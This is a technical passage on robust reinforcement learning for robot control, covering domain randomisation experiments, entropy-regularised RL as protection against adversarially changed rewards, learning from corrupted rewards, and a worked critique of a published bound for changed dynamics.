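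| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One environment with average parameters | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |
| All random episodes | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
| Worst 50% | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| Worst 20% | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| Worst 10% | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| Worst 5% | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

Plain randomisation nearly doubled the mean return. Compared with that, training on only the worst 10% of episodes lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on only the worst 5% gave lower values for both than training on the worst 10%. A smaller fraction doesn't always help, since training on the worst half gave slightly worse low-end returns than using every episode. A return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper stays up for the whole episode, so even with the best of these policies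 it probably fell in at least 5% of the tests.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing dozens of ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* introduced automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which sets them during training:

1. Each range starts as a single value, calibrated to the real robot.
2. In some episodes, the algorithm sets one parameter to the upper or lower end of its range and draws the others as usual.
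3. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. If the policy did well, that end moves outward by a fixed step, and if the policy did badly, it moves inward.
4. The policy keeps training on the current ranges throughout.

The researchers measured width as the average logarithm of the ranges' lengths, so an increase of 0.5 means a typical range is about 65% wider. In the test below, the hand had to turn a block to as many as 50 target orientations in a row. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

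| Ranges | Training time | Width | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 13.8 days | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| ADR | 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| ADR | 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| ADR | 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| ADR, larger scale | longer | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days. They scored about the same in simulation, but the ADR policy did almost five times as well on the real hand. Its randomisation ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide. The other rows don't separate the effect of wider ranges from that of longer training, because the ranges grew during training.

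Hand-tuned randomisation ranges worked much better in an earlier project, where a policy averaged 18.8 successes. The same policy averaged only 4.0 after the team changed the robot and its simulator, so ranges that suit one version of a robot may not suit the next.

The best ADR policy also completed a sequence of 43 rotations and flips, equivalent to solving a scrambled Rubik's cube, in two of ten real trials. The policy with hand-set ranges never completed half of the sequence. The successful runs used a cube with built-in sensors that measured its face angles. Training took about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

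Gradual widening also speeds up training. New policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges that ADR had found all learned more slowly than the one trained with ADR, and wider ranges slowed them further. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large ranges can make training diverge. Its method starts widening the ranges only after the policy reaches a set success rate.

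### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Cha and colleagues measured how randomisation width affects a walking policy for a 100-kilogram humanoid robot. They trained the policy with PPO in the Isaac Gym simulator and tested how closely it followed a commanded forward speed in another simulator, MuJoCo, with nominal parameters.

| | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and body mass, relative to nominal | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
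| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Longest delay | 5 ms | 10 ms | 15 ms |
| Error in forward speed | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

The narrow ranges gave the largest error, even though all the parameters had their nominal values. Switching simulators was probably enough to cause this. Cha and colleagues attribute the larger error with wide ranges to cautious behaviour. As in the floor example, if slippery floors become common enough in training, the policy shuffles on ordinary floors too. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly depended on width. All the ranges widened together, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

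*GzDRL* (2026) reports a benefit from much smaller ranges, but the cause is unclear. The task was to balance a pendulum on a flying quadrotor, with mass, inertia and motor response times varying by up to 10%. Over 1,000 varied test episodes, the randomised policy averaged 643 and the policy trained with fixed parameters averaged 440. But the fixed-parameter policy had scored 428 in its own training environment, so the variation doesn't seem to have hurt it. The randomised policy may simply have learned to balance better.

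Theory gives little practical guidance on how widely to randomise. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) describes a bound on the performance lost when a policy moves from uniformly randomised simulators to the real system. The bound grows as $N^3\log N$, where $N$ is the number of candidate simulators, so doubling $N$ makes it more than eight times as large. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds of this kind also assume a finite set of actions or something stricter, which excludes continuous motor torques.

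*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the real system to narrow the uncertainty, then randomising only what remains uncertain. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot from 2018 needed this approach, because randomising the dynamics alone wasn't enough and its developers first had to improve the simulated motors.

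Rajeswaran and colleagues updated the parameter distribution with data from the target environment, a simulated hopper whose mass and friction were far from the initial guess. After each episode, their algorithm gave more weight to parameter values that explained the observed motion well. It reached a return above 2,500 after five episodes and produced a good policy after eleven. They estimate that TRPO would need over 20,000 episodes to learn the task from scratch.

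### Parameters that nobody varied

Peng and colleagues also trained recurrent policies with one source of variation missing and tested them on the real arm.

| What stayed fixed in training | Success on the real robot | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 28 |
| Mass of the arm's parts | 64% | 22 |
| Puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| Time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| Sensor readings, which had no added noise | 25% | 12 |

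Irregular timing and sensor noise mattered more than either physical property, but a designer thinking about masses and friction could easily leave out timing and noise. Small control delays also spoiled the robust value iteration policy on the real Furuta pendulum.

Simulated tests may not reveal that training left out a kind of randomisation the policy needs. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) trained policies to make a car drift around a figure of eight. Leaving out random disturbances raised success in simulation from 75% to 80%, but with 100 trials each, the difference could be due to chance. Only the policy trained with every kind of randomisation worked on the real car.

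Varying some parameters in training sometimes makes a policy robust to changes in a parameter that was held fixed. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper policy with a fixed torso mass while varying friction, damping and inertia. The policy still worked across a broad range of torso masses, though not as well as one trained on varied masses.

Other changes are beyond what the simulator can produce. Cha and colleagues show that changing a simulator's parameters is equivalent to keeping the nominal physics and adding a torque that is a function of the state. The simulator's equations fix the form of this function. If they describe only rigid joints, no choice of mass or damping will make a joint springy.

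They instead produce the extra torque with a small neural network whose weights are redrawn at random for each episode and never trained. The policy is therefore trained against many functions of the state, including ones that don't correspond to any physical parameter. In a test with springs added to the joints and a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, policies trained with ordinary randomisation slowed from an average of 0.42 m/s to a standstill, and two of the three fell. Those trained with random networks slowed from 0.83 to 0.36 m/s. The ordinary policies were already slow without the springs, so only part of the gap reflects robustness to them. On the real robot, with heavier feet, extra batteries and a soft gym mat to cross, all the ordinary policies fell and all those trained with random networks kept walking.

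### Randomisation compared with an adversary

Whether domain randomisation beats adversarial training depends on what changes in the test. In Lee and Lee's single-pendulum results, randomising the masses worked better than RARL at the worst mass combination but worse under a strong, steady force. Each method did better on the kind of change used in its training. The randomised ranges covered every mass in the test, while RARL trained against forces of up to 2.5 with the masses fixed.

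Randomising forces during training worked less well than randomising masses. The policy trained with random forces had a cost of 39.23 at its worst mass combination, the highest of the seven methods and more than three times that of the policy trained with random masses. In the broader benchmark by Chen and colleagues, SAC with domain randomisation did best among the online methods when the dynamics changed, but another method did best when the actions or observations changed.

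## How entropy protects against changed rewards

The methods described so far all add something to the base algorithm, such as a worst-case update, an adversary or a randomised simulator. SAC adds none of these, but its entropy bonus makes the policy vary its actions, which makes it harder to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always picks rock loses to anyone who notices. For changed rewards, this idea can be stated exactly, since a policy's return plus its entropy bonus equals its worst-case return over a certain set of reward functions. Eysenbach and Levine proved a first version in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), and their 2021 paper added an explicit budget. Whether the result is useful depends on which reward functions the set contains.

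### From an entropy bonus to a worst case

In a single decision, suppose an adversary lowers the reward of each action $a$ by $\delta(a)$, where a negative $\delta(a)$ raises it. The adversary's budget $\epsilon$ limits these cuts:

$$\alpha\log\sum_a e^{\delta(a)/\alpha}\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the entropy coefficient. The exponential makes large cuts expensive. To find the worst cuts for a policy $\pi$, let

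$$q(a)=\frac{e^{\delta(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{\delta(b)/\alpha}} .$$

These numbers are positive and add up to 1, so $q$ is itself a probability distribution over actions. Writing the cuts in terms of $q$ turns the policy's expected reward into

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\big(r_0(a)-\delta(a)\big)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,r_0(a)+\alpha\mathcal H(\pi)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)-\alpha\log\sum_b e^{\delta(b)/\alpha}.$$

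The KL term is never negative. To make the total as low as possible, the adversary sets $q=\pi$, which removes the KL term, and spends its whole budget, which makes the last term $-\epsilon$. The worst case is therefore

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_a\pi(a)\big(r_0(a)-\delta(a)\big)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,r_0(a)+\alpha\mathcal H(\pi)-\epsilon .$$

With a budget of zero, the right side equals the MaxEnt objective. The worst-case reward is $r_0(a)-\alpha\log\pi(a)$, so the term added to $r_0(a)$ is smallest for the actions that the policy takes most often. This is an example of convex duality, which lets a function such as entropy be written as the optimal value of an optimisation problem.

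Eysenbach and Levine's result covers whole episodes, where the budget limits the expected total. The adversary gains nothing by concentrating the budget on a few states, because the loss of return depends only on that total. Eysenbach and Levine state that the equality holds for some positive budget, but the calculation above gives it only for a budget of zero. Their proof drops the constant $-\epsilon$, which doesn't change the best policy but does change the value it guarantees.

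Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a more general result. It covers any convex penalty on how often the policy visits each state and action, including the penalties used to imitate an expert. Their adversary has no fixed budget and instead pays for changing the reward. For SAC, the price of changing $r_0$ to $r'$ is

$$\alpha\,\max_s\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim u}\big[e^{(r_0(s,a)-r'(s,a))/\alpha}\big]-1\Big),$$

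where $u$ picks actions uniformly at random. The adversary moves first, and the agent replies with the best ordinary policy for $r'$. Husain and colleagues prove that the agent's return plus the adversary's price comes to the same value as the regularised objective, so the order of moves doesn't matter.

They also prove that the regularised policy is optimal in the ordinary, unregularised problem with the worst-case reward. For SAC, this doesn't distinguish it from any other policy, because the worst-case reward has the form $V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]$ for some function $V$. Every policy earns the same return under a reward of this form, so an ordinary learner couldn't find the robust policy by training on it.

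### A bandit with two arms

The simplest example is a bandit, a problem with one decision and no later states. Suppose the first arm gives a reward of 2, the second gives 1, and $\alpha=1$. The rewards differ by 1, like the Q-values of 10 and 9 in the earlier SAC example, so the MaxEnt policy again has probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Its expected reward is 1.731 and its entropy is 0.582, so the objective is 2.313.

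The adversary's rewards are $2-\log 0.731=2.313$ for the first arm and $1-\log 0.269=2.313$ for the second. Because these rewards are equal, the policy can't increase its expected reward by changing its probabilities. The adversary has already chosen the worst rewards for those probabilities, so the policy and the adversary are in equilibrium.

But 2.313 is higher than either arm's original reward. The adversary has raised both rewards, and with a budget of zero it must, because the limit $e^{\delta(1)}+e^{\delta(2)}\le 1$ holds only if each $\delta$ is negative. Even the original reward is outside the set, because leaving both arms unchanged gives a sum of 2. The guarantee therefore doesn't help a designer who fears that the true rewards may be lower.

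### Measuring from a uniform policy

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, fix this by replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty on the KL divergence from a uniform policy. With $A$ actions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u)=\log A-\mathcal H(\pi),$$

so the objective falls by the constant $\alpha\log A$ and the best policy stays the same. But the set of rewards changes. The average of $e^{\delta(a)/\alpha}$ over the actions must now be at most 1, whereas before the sum had to be at most 1. The original reward qualifies, and the adversary can cut some rewards if it raises others enough.

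In the bandit, the value becomes $2.313-\log 2=1.620$. The adversary lowers the first reward by 0.380 and raises the second by 0.620, so both arms have a reward of 1.620. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Original reward | Worst case, entropy version | Worst case, KL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first arm | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.307 |
| MaxEnt policy | 1.731 | 2.313 | 1.620 |
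| Each arm half the time | 1.500 | 2.193 | 1.500 |

The two worst-case columns differ by 0.693 in every row, so they rank the policies in the same order. In the KL version, the MaxEnt policy has an expected reward 0.269 lower than always choosing the first arm, but its worst case is 0.313 better.

The correction is the same as giving the original adversary a budget of $\log 2$, since an average of at most 1 over two arms means a sum of at most 2. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula that counts the budget from the KL version. For one decision, it becomes

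$$\text{worst case}=\sum_a\pi(a)\,r_0(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u)-\epsilon .$$

Each unit of budget lowers the guaranteed value by one unit. With $\epsilon=0.5$, both arms of the bandit give a reward of 1.120. The best policy changes only with $\alpha$ and is the same for every budget, so a designer can't make it more cautious by assuming a stronger adversary.

The KL version also avoids a problem with continuous actions. Their entropy depends on the units of the action and can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1. For example, a uniform policy has an entropy of $\log 2$ per torque if torques run from −1 to 1, but zero if they run from −0.5 to 0.5, while the KL divergence is the same in both cases.

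For a locomotion policy, the guaranteed return can be far below the nominal return. Haarnoja and colleagues set SAC's entropy target for HalfCheetah at −6, while a uniform policy over its six torques has an entropy of 4.16. A policy at the target therefore has a KL divergence of about 10.2 from the uniform policy. With $\alpha=0.2$, the guaranteed reward is about 2 points per step below the nominal reward, or 2,000 points over a 1,000-step episode.

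In a task with many states, the adversary changes rewards by the same rule in each state. It lowers an action's reward by that action's value minus the state's overall value, which includes the KL penalty. Brekelmans and colleagues show this in a grid where the agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. On the square beside the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the rewards for moving towards the water. When $\alpha$ is small, these changes are weak and the policy is almost deterministic.

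### Whether more entropy protects more

Eysenbach and Levine reached the surprising conclusion that a higher entropy coefficient $\alpha$ shrinks the set of protected rewards. This is correct for the set they define. In the bandit, raising both rewards by 1 is an allowed change at $\alpha=1$, where the sum of the exponentials is 0.74, but not at $\alpha=2$, where the sum is 1.21.

Brekelmans and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion with the KL version. Suppose the adversary cuts the first reward to 1.5 and raises the second to 3. At $\alpha=0.5$ the average of the exponentials is 1.37, which is over the limit, so the change is not allowed. At $\alpha=1$ it is 0.89, so the change is allowed.

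Both conclusions follow from the same duality. The left sides of the two budget limits have these equivalent forms:

$$\alpha\log\sum_a e^{\delta(a)/\alpha}=\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a)\delta(a)+\alpha\mathcal H(\pi)\Big\},$$

$$\alpha\log\frac1A\sum_a e^{\delta(a)/\alpha}=\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a)\delta(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u)\Big\}.$$

The first expression rises with $\alpha$ for any fixed cuts, so fewer changes fit within the budget. The second never rises with $\alpha$, so more changes fit. The two expressions differ by the constant $\alpha\log A$. As $\alpha$ grows, the guaranteed value in the entropy version includes a larger bonus, and fewer reward functions can meet that guarantee.

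The table shows the bandit's best policy at four values of $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Probability of the first arm | Original reward | MaxEnt objective | Worst case, KL version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.931 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.881 | 2.063 | 1.717 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.731 | 2.313 | 1.620 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 1.550 | 4.991 | 1.525 |

At $\alpha=5$ the MaxEnt objective is 4.991, although neither arm gives a reward above 2. The KL version is 1.525, barely more than the average reward from choosing an arm at random under the original rewards. A larger $\alpha$ protects against more reward functions but guarantees a lower reward under each one.

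The KL version resolves the dispute in practice, because its set includes the original reward and its guarantee never exceeds the best original return. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the adversary can't lower any action's reward. As $\alpha$ grows without bound, the adversary can make any change that doesn't lower the average reward over the actions. Ashlag and colleagues prove similar limits for a bonus on the entropy of the states that the policy visits, and they expect policy entropy to behave the same way. The second formula above confirms this for the size of the set.

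### Changes that hit every action alike

The entropy bonus gives no useful protection when a change lowers the reward of all actions in a state equally. If every action loses $c$, the second formula gives $c$, so the change uses as much of the budget as it takes from the return. The guarantee then shows only that a change that lowers the return by $c$ lowers it by at most $c$. This is a serious gap for locomotion, where the reward comes mostly from the robot's speed and one step's torques change the speed only a little.

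Ashlag and colleagues address this gap with the bonus on state entropy. Suppose a robot spends all its time in two corridors, each of which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the bonus has a coefficient of 1. If the robot always uses the same corridor, the adversary can lower that corridor's reward to 0.31 by raising the reward of the empty one. If the robot divides its time equally between them, its worst-case reward stays at 1 per step. Ashlag and colleagues describe policy entropy as protection against an adversary with local information about each state, and state entropy as protection against one with information about where the policy spends its time.

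A guarantee over the whole set also doesn't mean that the random policy does best under the changes a designer has in mind. Eysenbach and Levine give an example in which actions range from −10 to 10 and the reward falls by $(a-a^*)^2$ as the action moves away from a desired action $a^*$. The adversary moves the desired action by $\Delta$ and halves the penalty. With the KL version at $\alpha=1$ and no extra budget, this change is allowed if

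$$\Delta^2+\tfrac12\log(2\pi)\le\log 20,$$

or if $\Delta$ is at most about 1.44. (Their own condition has an additional $\log 20$ on the left, which the integral doesn't produce.) If the rest of the reward doesn't depend on the action, the MaxEnt policy follows a normal distribution around the old $a^*$ with variance 1/2. Its expected penalty after the change is $\Delta^2/2+1/4$. Always choosing the old $a^*$ costs only $\Delta^2/2$, which is lower for every possible shift.

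The deterministic policy is fragile under other reward changes in the set. An adversary who knows which action the policy will take can heavily penalize that action while leaving the rewards of nearby actions almost unchanged. Random actions protect against such narrow penalties, but a designer who expects only smooth changes has little reason to give up reward for that protection.

The guarantee also disappears if the policy is made deterministic. Eysenbach and Levine note that many papers train a stochastic MaxEnt policy and then evaluate its deterministic version. In the bandit, switching to the deterministic version lowers the worst case from 1.620 to 1.307. With continuous actions, the KL divergence of a deterministic policy is infinite, so there is no finite guarantee.

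### Choosing which rewards to protect

Ordinary MaxEnt training protects a set of rewards that the designer didn't choose. To protect a chosen set, the designer has to train on a different reward. Eysenbach and Levine show that with $\alpha=1$, a training reward $r^*$ is suitable if

$$\sum_a e^{r^*(a)-r'(a)}\le 1$$

for every reward $r'$ in the chosen set. The MaxEnt objective on $r^*$ is then a lower bound on the policy's worst-case return over that set.

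Suppose the rewards for the two arms are either 2 and 0 or 0 and 2, and the designer doesn't know which. The highest suitable reward that treats both arms equally is −0.127 for each. MaxEnt training on this reward gives a policy that picks each arm half the time. Its expected reward is 1 in both cases, which is the best possible worst case. The lower bound is only 0.566, so the method can find the best policy even when its bound is far below that policy's true worst case.

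To test this approach, Eysenbach and Levine generated ten problems, each with five arms and five possible reward functions. On average, the approach's worst case was 91% of the best achievable value, compared with 60% for a uniform policy and 56% for a policy that chose the arm with the highest minimum reward. Finding $r^*$ still requires optimising over the whole set of reward functions, so the method doesn't avoid the computational burden of robust training.

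Eysenbach and Levine also consider an agent that keeps trying to reach a hidden goal until it succeeds. If $p$ gives the probability of each goal, the agent needs the fewest attempts on average when it chooses goals with probabilities proportional to $\sqrt p$. MaxEnt training with the reward $\tfrac12\log p$ produces this policy for single decisions.

For example, suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar with probability 0.1. A policy that always looks left never finds the cookie when it is in the right jar. Looking left 90% of the time takes 2 attempts on average, while the square-root rule looks left 75% of the time and takes 1.6. An agent that remembers its first attempt takes 1.1 on average, because it can look left first and then right if the left jar is empty. Randomness substitutes for memory here, as a cautious push did for the memoryless policies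 under domain randomisation.

### Experiments with changed rewards

Eysenbach and Levine first compared MaxEnt learning on five-armed bandits with fictitious play, which repeatedly chooses the best policy against the adversary's past rewards and the worst reward against past policies. Across ten problems, MaxEnt learning converged to the best worst-case reward. Fictitious play did about as well when it saw the rewards of all five arms but failed when it saw only the reward of the arm it had chosen, so its failure came largely from missing information.

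In their 2021 paper, Eysenbach and Levine trained policies on four continuous-control tasks from Gym, using five random seeds. They compared MaxEnt RL (with an entropy coefficient of 1/5) with fictitious play and with SVG-0, which trains a stochastic policy without an entropy bonus. According to their curves, both MaxEnt and standard RL learned to earn the ordinary reward, but only MaxEnt RL did well on the worst-case reward.

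This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test rewarded entropy, which MaxEnt RL trains for and SVG-0 does not. The worst-case reward was $r_0-\log\pi$, whose average is the policy's ordinary reward plus its entropy. The result shows that the optimisation works, but not how the policies would perform if a designer had made a plausible mistake in the reward.

Husain and colleagues tested something closer to such a mistake. They trained SAC on an altered reward with various entropy coefficients, then measured the true reward over 1,000 episodes.

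| Task | Alteration during training | Effect of entropy on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | adds about 5 to any reward of −5 or less | some entropy helped, but a coefficient of 1 lowered performance |
| HalfCheetah | adds about 3 to any reward of 0 or less | some entropy helped, but a coefficient of 2.5 lowered performance |

In Pendulum, a step whose reward was just under −5 now gets about 0, as much as a step in the upright position. The theorem doesn't explain why entropy helps here, because most of the change in reward depends on the state rather than the action, which is the gap described above.

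Exploration is at least as plausible an explanation, especially in HalfCheetah. Under the altered reward, a motionless cheetah earns about 3 per step, or 3,000 per episode. Fast running is still the best behaviour, earning more than 5,000, but a learner can settle for standing still. Random actions make the learner more likely to discover running. Measuring the policies' returns under the altered reward as well would help separate the two explanations, because better exploration should raise those returns too, while robustness should matter mainly when the reward changes.

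### Learning from corrupted rewards

If the corruption follows a known pattern, a learner can correct the rewards before training on them. Wang and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, treat corruption as random switching between a finite number of reward levels. A confusion matrix $C$ gives the probability that the learner observes level $j$ when the true level is $i$. If $R$ lists the true levels, the learner replaces each observed level with the corresponding entry of

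$$\hat R=C^{-1}R .$$

The replacement rewards equal the true reward on average. Suppose the true reward is 1 or 0 and the learner sees the wrong one 20% of the time. It replaces an observed 1 with 1.333 and an observed 0 with −0.333. When the true reward is 1, the average replacement is $0.8\times1.333-0.2\times0.333=1$, and when the true reward is 0, the average is 0.

The correction raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.4 to 0.67, and it may be unnecessary. Without it, the average observed reward is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the true reward, which ranks policies correctly if all episodes have the same length. If episodes can end early, the extra 0.2 per step rewards longer episodes and can change which policy is best. With three or more reward levels, corruption can change the ranking even when episodes have a fixed length.

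The learner usually has to estimate the confusion matrix. Wang and colleagues collect several rewards for the same state and action and take the most common one as the true reward. This works if the correct reward is more common than any single wrong one, but it fails if the reward function is consistently wrong.

Liu and colleagues take a different approach, based on potential-based reward shaping. Shaping picks a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode, these terms cancel except at the start:

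$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount on average, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An ordinary uncertainty set contains many rewards that differ only by shaping, and an adversary that learns from noisy samples can waste updates switching between them without making the policy's task any harder. Liu and colleagues keep one reward from each group that differs only by shaping, and prove that this doesn't change the worst-case return, provided that $\Phi$ is zero at the start state.

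Finding the representative of every reward that the adversary considers would be expensive, so their practical algorithm does it only for the training reward. It alternates between two steps:

1. It learns a $\Phi$ that makes the shaped reward as small as possible, using the discrepancy measure from the uncertainty set.
2. It trains the policy on the shaped reward with an entropy or KL term.

This gives a lower bound on the worst-case return for most regularisers, and the exact value for entropy and KL divergence. Liu and colleagues report that their method earns higher returns than representative robust methods in every environment, reaches strong performance in fewer training steps, and loses less performance when the rewards shift.

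Shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return and leaves the entropy bonus unchanged, so a perfect optimiser would find the same MaxEnt policy with or without it. The improvement must therefore come from easier learning, perhaps because the critic has simpler values to estimate. Shaping also can't undo corruption that changes which behaviour earns the most reward. If the training reward consistently favours running backwards, every shaped version does too.

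## What entropy guarantees when the dynamics change

Changed dynamics, unlike a changed reward, can alter which states a policy visits, so one early difference can affect every later step. When only the reward changes, the return plus an entropy bonus exactly equals the worst-case return. For changed dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound on the worst-case return, and that return is measured with a different reward from the one used in training.

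### The dynamics theorem

Their Theorem 4.2 covers episodes of $T$ steps with positive rewards, no discounting and an entropy coefficient of 1. The adversary replaces the nominal dynamics $P_0$ with $\tilde P$. The divergence between the two along a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$d(P_0,\tilde P;\tau)=\sum_{t}\log\sum_{a',s'}\frac{P_0(s'\mid s_t,a')}{\tilde P(s'\mid s_t,a')},$$

with integrals instead of the inner sum for continuous states and actions. The ratio is large when the adversary makes a normally common transition rare. The adversary may choose any dynamics whose expected divergence, over the trajectories that the policy produces in the nominal environment, is at most $\epsilon$.

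To protect the return on a reward $r_0$, the designer has to train on a pessimistic version of it:

$$\bar r(s_t,a_t)=\frac1T\log r_0(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal H\big[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

The logarithm heavily penalizes very low rewards. The second term, the entropy of the next state, favours states where the outcome is already random and the adversary gains less by interfering. If the dynamics are equally random everywhere, this term is a constant and the designer can ignore it. Otherwise, computing it requires a model of the dynamics.

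The published theorem is

$$\min_{\tilde P}\ J_{\mathrm{MaxEnt}}(\pi;\tilde P,r_0)\ \ge\ T\exp\big(J_{\mathrm{MaxEnt}}(\pi;P_0,\bar r)\big),$$

where $J_{\mathrm{MaxEnt}}$ is the expected return plus the policy's entropy bonus. Eysenbach and Levine stress that MaxEnt RL isn't robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Training on an ordinary reward $r$ protects a different reward, proportional to $e^{Tr}$ if the dynamics are equally random everywhere. In a 1,000-step episode, a step that earns 1.01 in training then counts about 22,000 times as much as a step that earns 1.

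### The proof

The proof first turns a change in the dynamics into a change in the reward. Let $\Delta_t=\log\big(P_0/\tilde P\big)$ for the transition at step $t$. Reweighting nominal trajectories by how likely they are under $\tilde P$, and then using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives

$$\log\mathbb E_{\tilde P}\Big[\sum_t r_0\Big]\ \ge\ \log T+\mathbb E_{P_0}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\frac1T\log r_0-\Delta_t\Big)\Big].$$

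The right side uses only nominal trajectories, and $\Delta_t$ acts like a cut in the reward.

The second step replaces the adversary's budget with a penalty of one unit for each unit of divergence, so the adversary may now choose any dynamics. This is a standard technique, but the penalty should apply to the divergence minus the budget, so the formula needs a constant $-\epsilon$. The published proof omits this constant, as it did for rewards. It also drops the requirement that the adversary's probabilities add up to 1, which does not invalidate a lower bound because removing a constraint cannot raise the minimum.

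The third step applies the duality used for rewards to actions and next states jointly. The adversary's worst-case choice gives exactly the joint entropy of the action and the next state. This is the sum of the policy's entropy and the next-state entropy, which together with the logarithm of the reward make up the MaxEnt objective on $\bar r$.

### A two-step check

A small example shows that the missing constant matters. Suppose there is one state, two actions and a reward of 1 at each of two steps. The best MaxEnt policy picks each action half the time. The logarithm of the reward is 0 and the next state is certain, so the pessimistic reward is always 0. The policy's entropy is $\log 2$ per step, or $\log 4$ in total, so the published bound is $2\times e^{\log 4}=8$.

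| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Return | 2 |
| Return plus entropy bonus | 3.39 |
| Published lower bound | 8 |
| Lower bound with $-\epsilon$ restored | 2 |

No change in the dynamics could make the published bound true, since every step earns 1 wherever the policy goes. The corrected statement is

$$\mathbb E_{\tilde P}\Big[\sum_t r_0\Big]\ \ge\ T\exp\big(J_{\mathrm{MaxEnt}}(\pi;P_0,\bar r)-\epsilon\big).$$

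In the example, even unchanged dynamics have a divergence of $\log 2$ per step, because the sum runs over two actions and each ratio is 1. The smallest budget that includes the nominal environment is therefore $\log 4$, and the corrected bound is $2\times e^{\log4-\log4}=2$, which equals the true return. Eysenbach and Levine's corollary for rewards and dynamics that change together has the same error.

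### Policy entropy and the adversary's budget

Their Lemma 4.3 is meant to show that the set of protected dynamics isn't trivially small. For discrete actions, it gives the budget as

$$\epsilon=T\,\mathbb E\big[\mathcal H_{\tilde P}[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t]+\mathcal H_\pi[a_t\mid s_t]\big]\ \ge\ T\,\mathbb E\big[\mathcal H_\pi[a_t\mid s_t]\big].$$

The budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy, so Eysenbach and Levine advise designers who want more robustness to raise the entropy coefficient.

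But the unchanged dynamics can use up even a large budget. With $A$ actions, the nominal environment has a divergence of at least $T\log A$, which is also the most total entropy the policy can have. The lemma's lower bound is therefore too small to guarantee that the budget covers any change in the dynamics. Unless the policy is uniform, it doesn't even guarantee that the budget covers the nominal environment.

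The constant also changes what a larger budget means. In the corrected bound, each extra unit of $\epsilon$ divides the guaranteed return by about 2.7. If $\epsilon$ takes the value in the lemma, policy entropy appears once as a bonus and once in the budget, and the two cancel. What remains is the result of the proof's first step:

$$\mathbb E_{\tilde P}\Big[\sum_t r_0\Big]\ \ge\ T\exp\Big(\mathbb E_{P_0}\Big[\frac1T\sum_t\log r_0\Big]-\mathbb E_{P_0}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0\,\|\,\tilde P\big)\Big]\Big).$$

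This holds for any policy, including a deterministic one. Randomness can still help if the adversary changes the effects of only some actions, because a policy that varies its actions uses the altered ones only some of the time. A heavier torso changes the effects of every action, so this argument gives little reason to expect randomness to protect against it.

Eysenbach and Levine also connect the lemma to SAC's entropy target. For HalfCheetah, that target is −6 per step, so the corresponding lower bound on the budget would be negative. Raising the entropy coefficient can also harm training. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) found in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that entropy maximisation can make training fail on control tasks that need precise, low-entropy policies, even when algorithms without it succeed.

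### How much the corrected bound guarantees

For long episodes, the guarantee is very weak. Suppose an adversary shifts each next state by 0.14 standard deviations of Gaussian noise. The KL divergence is 0.01 per step, but it adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps. If the reward is 1 per step, the return is 1,000 under any dynamics. Even the stronger bound from the proof's first step guarantees a return of only 0.045.

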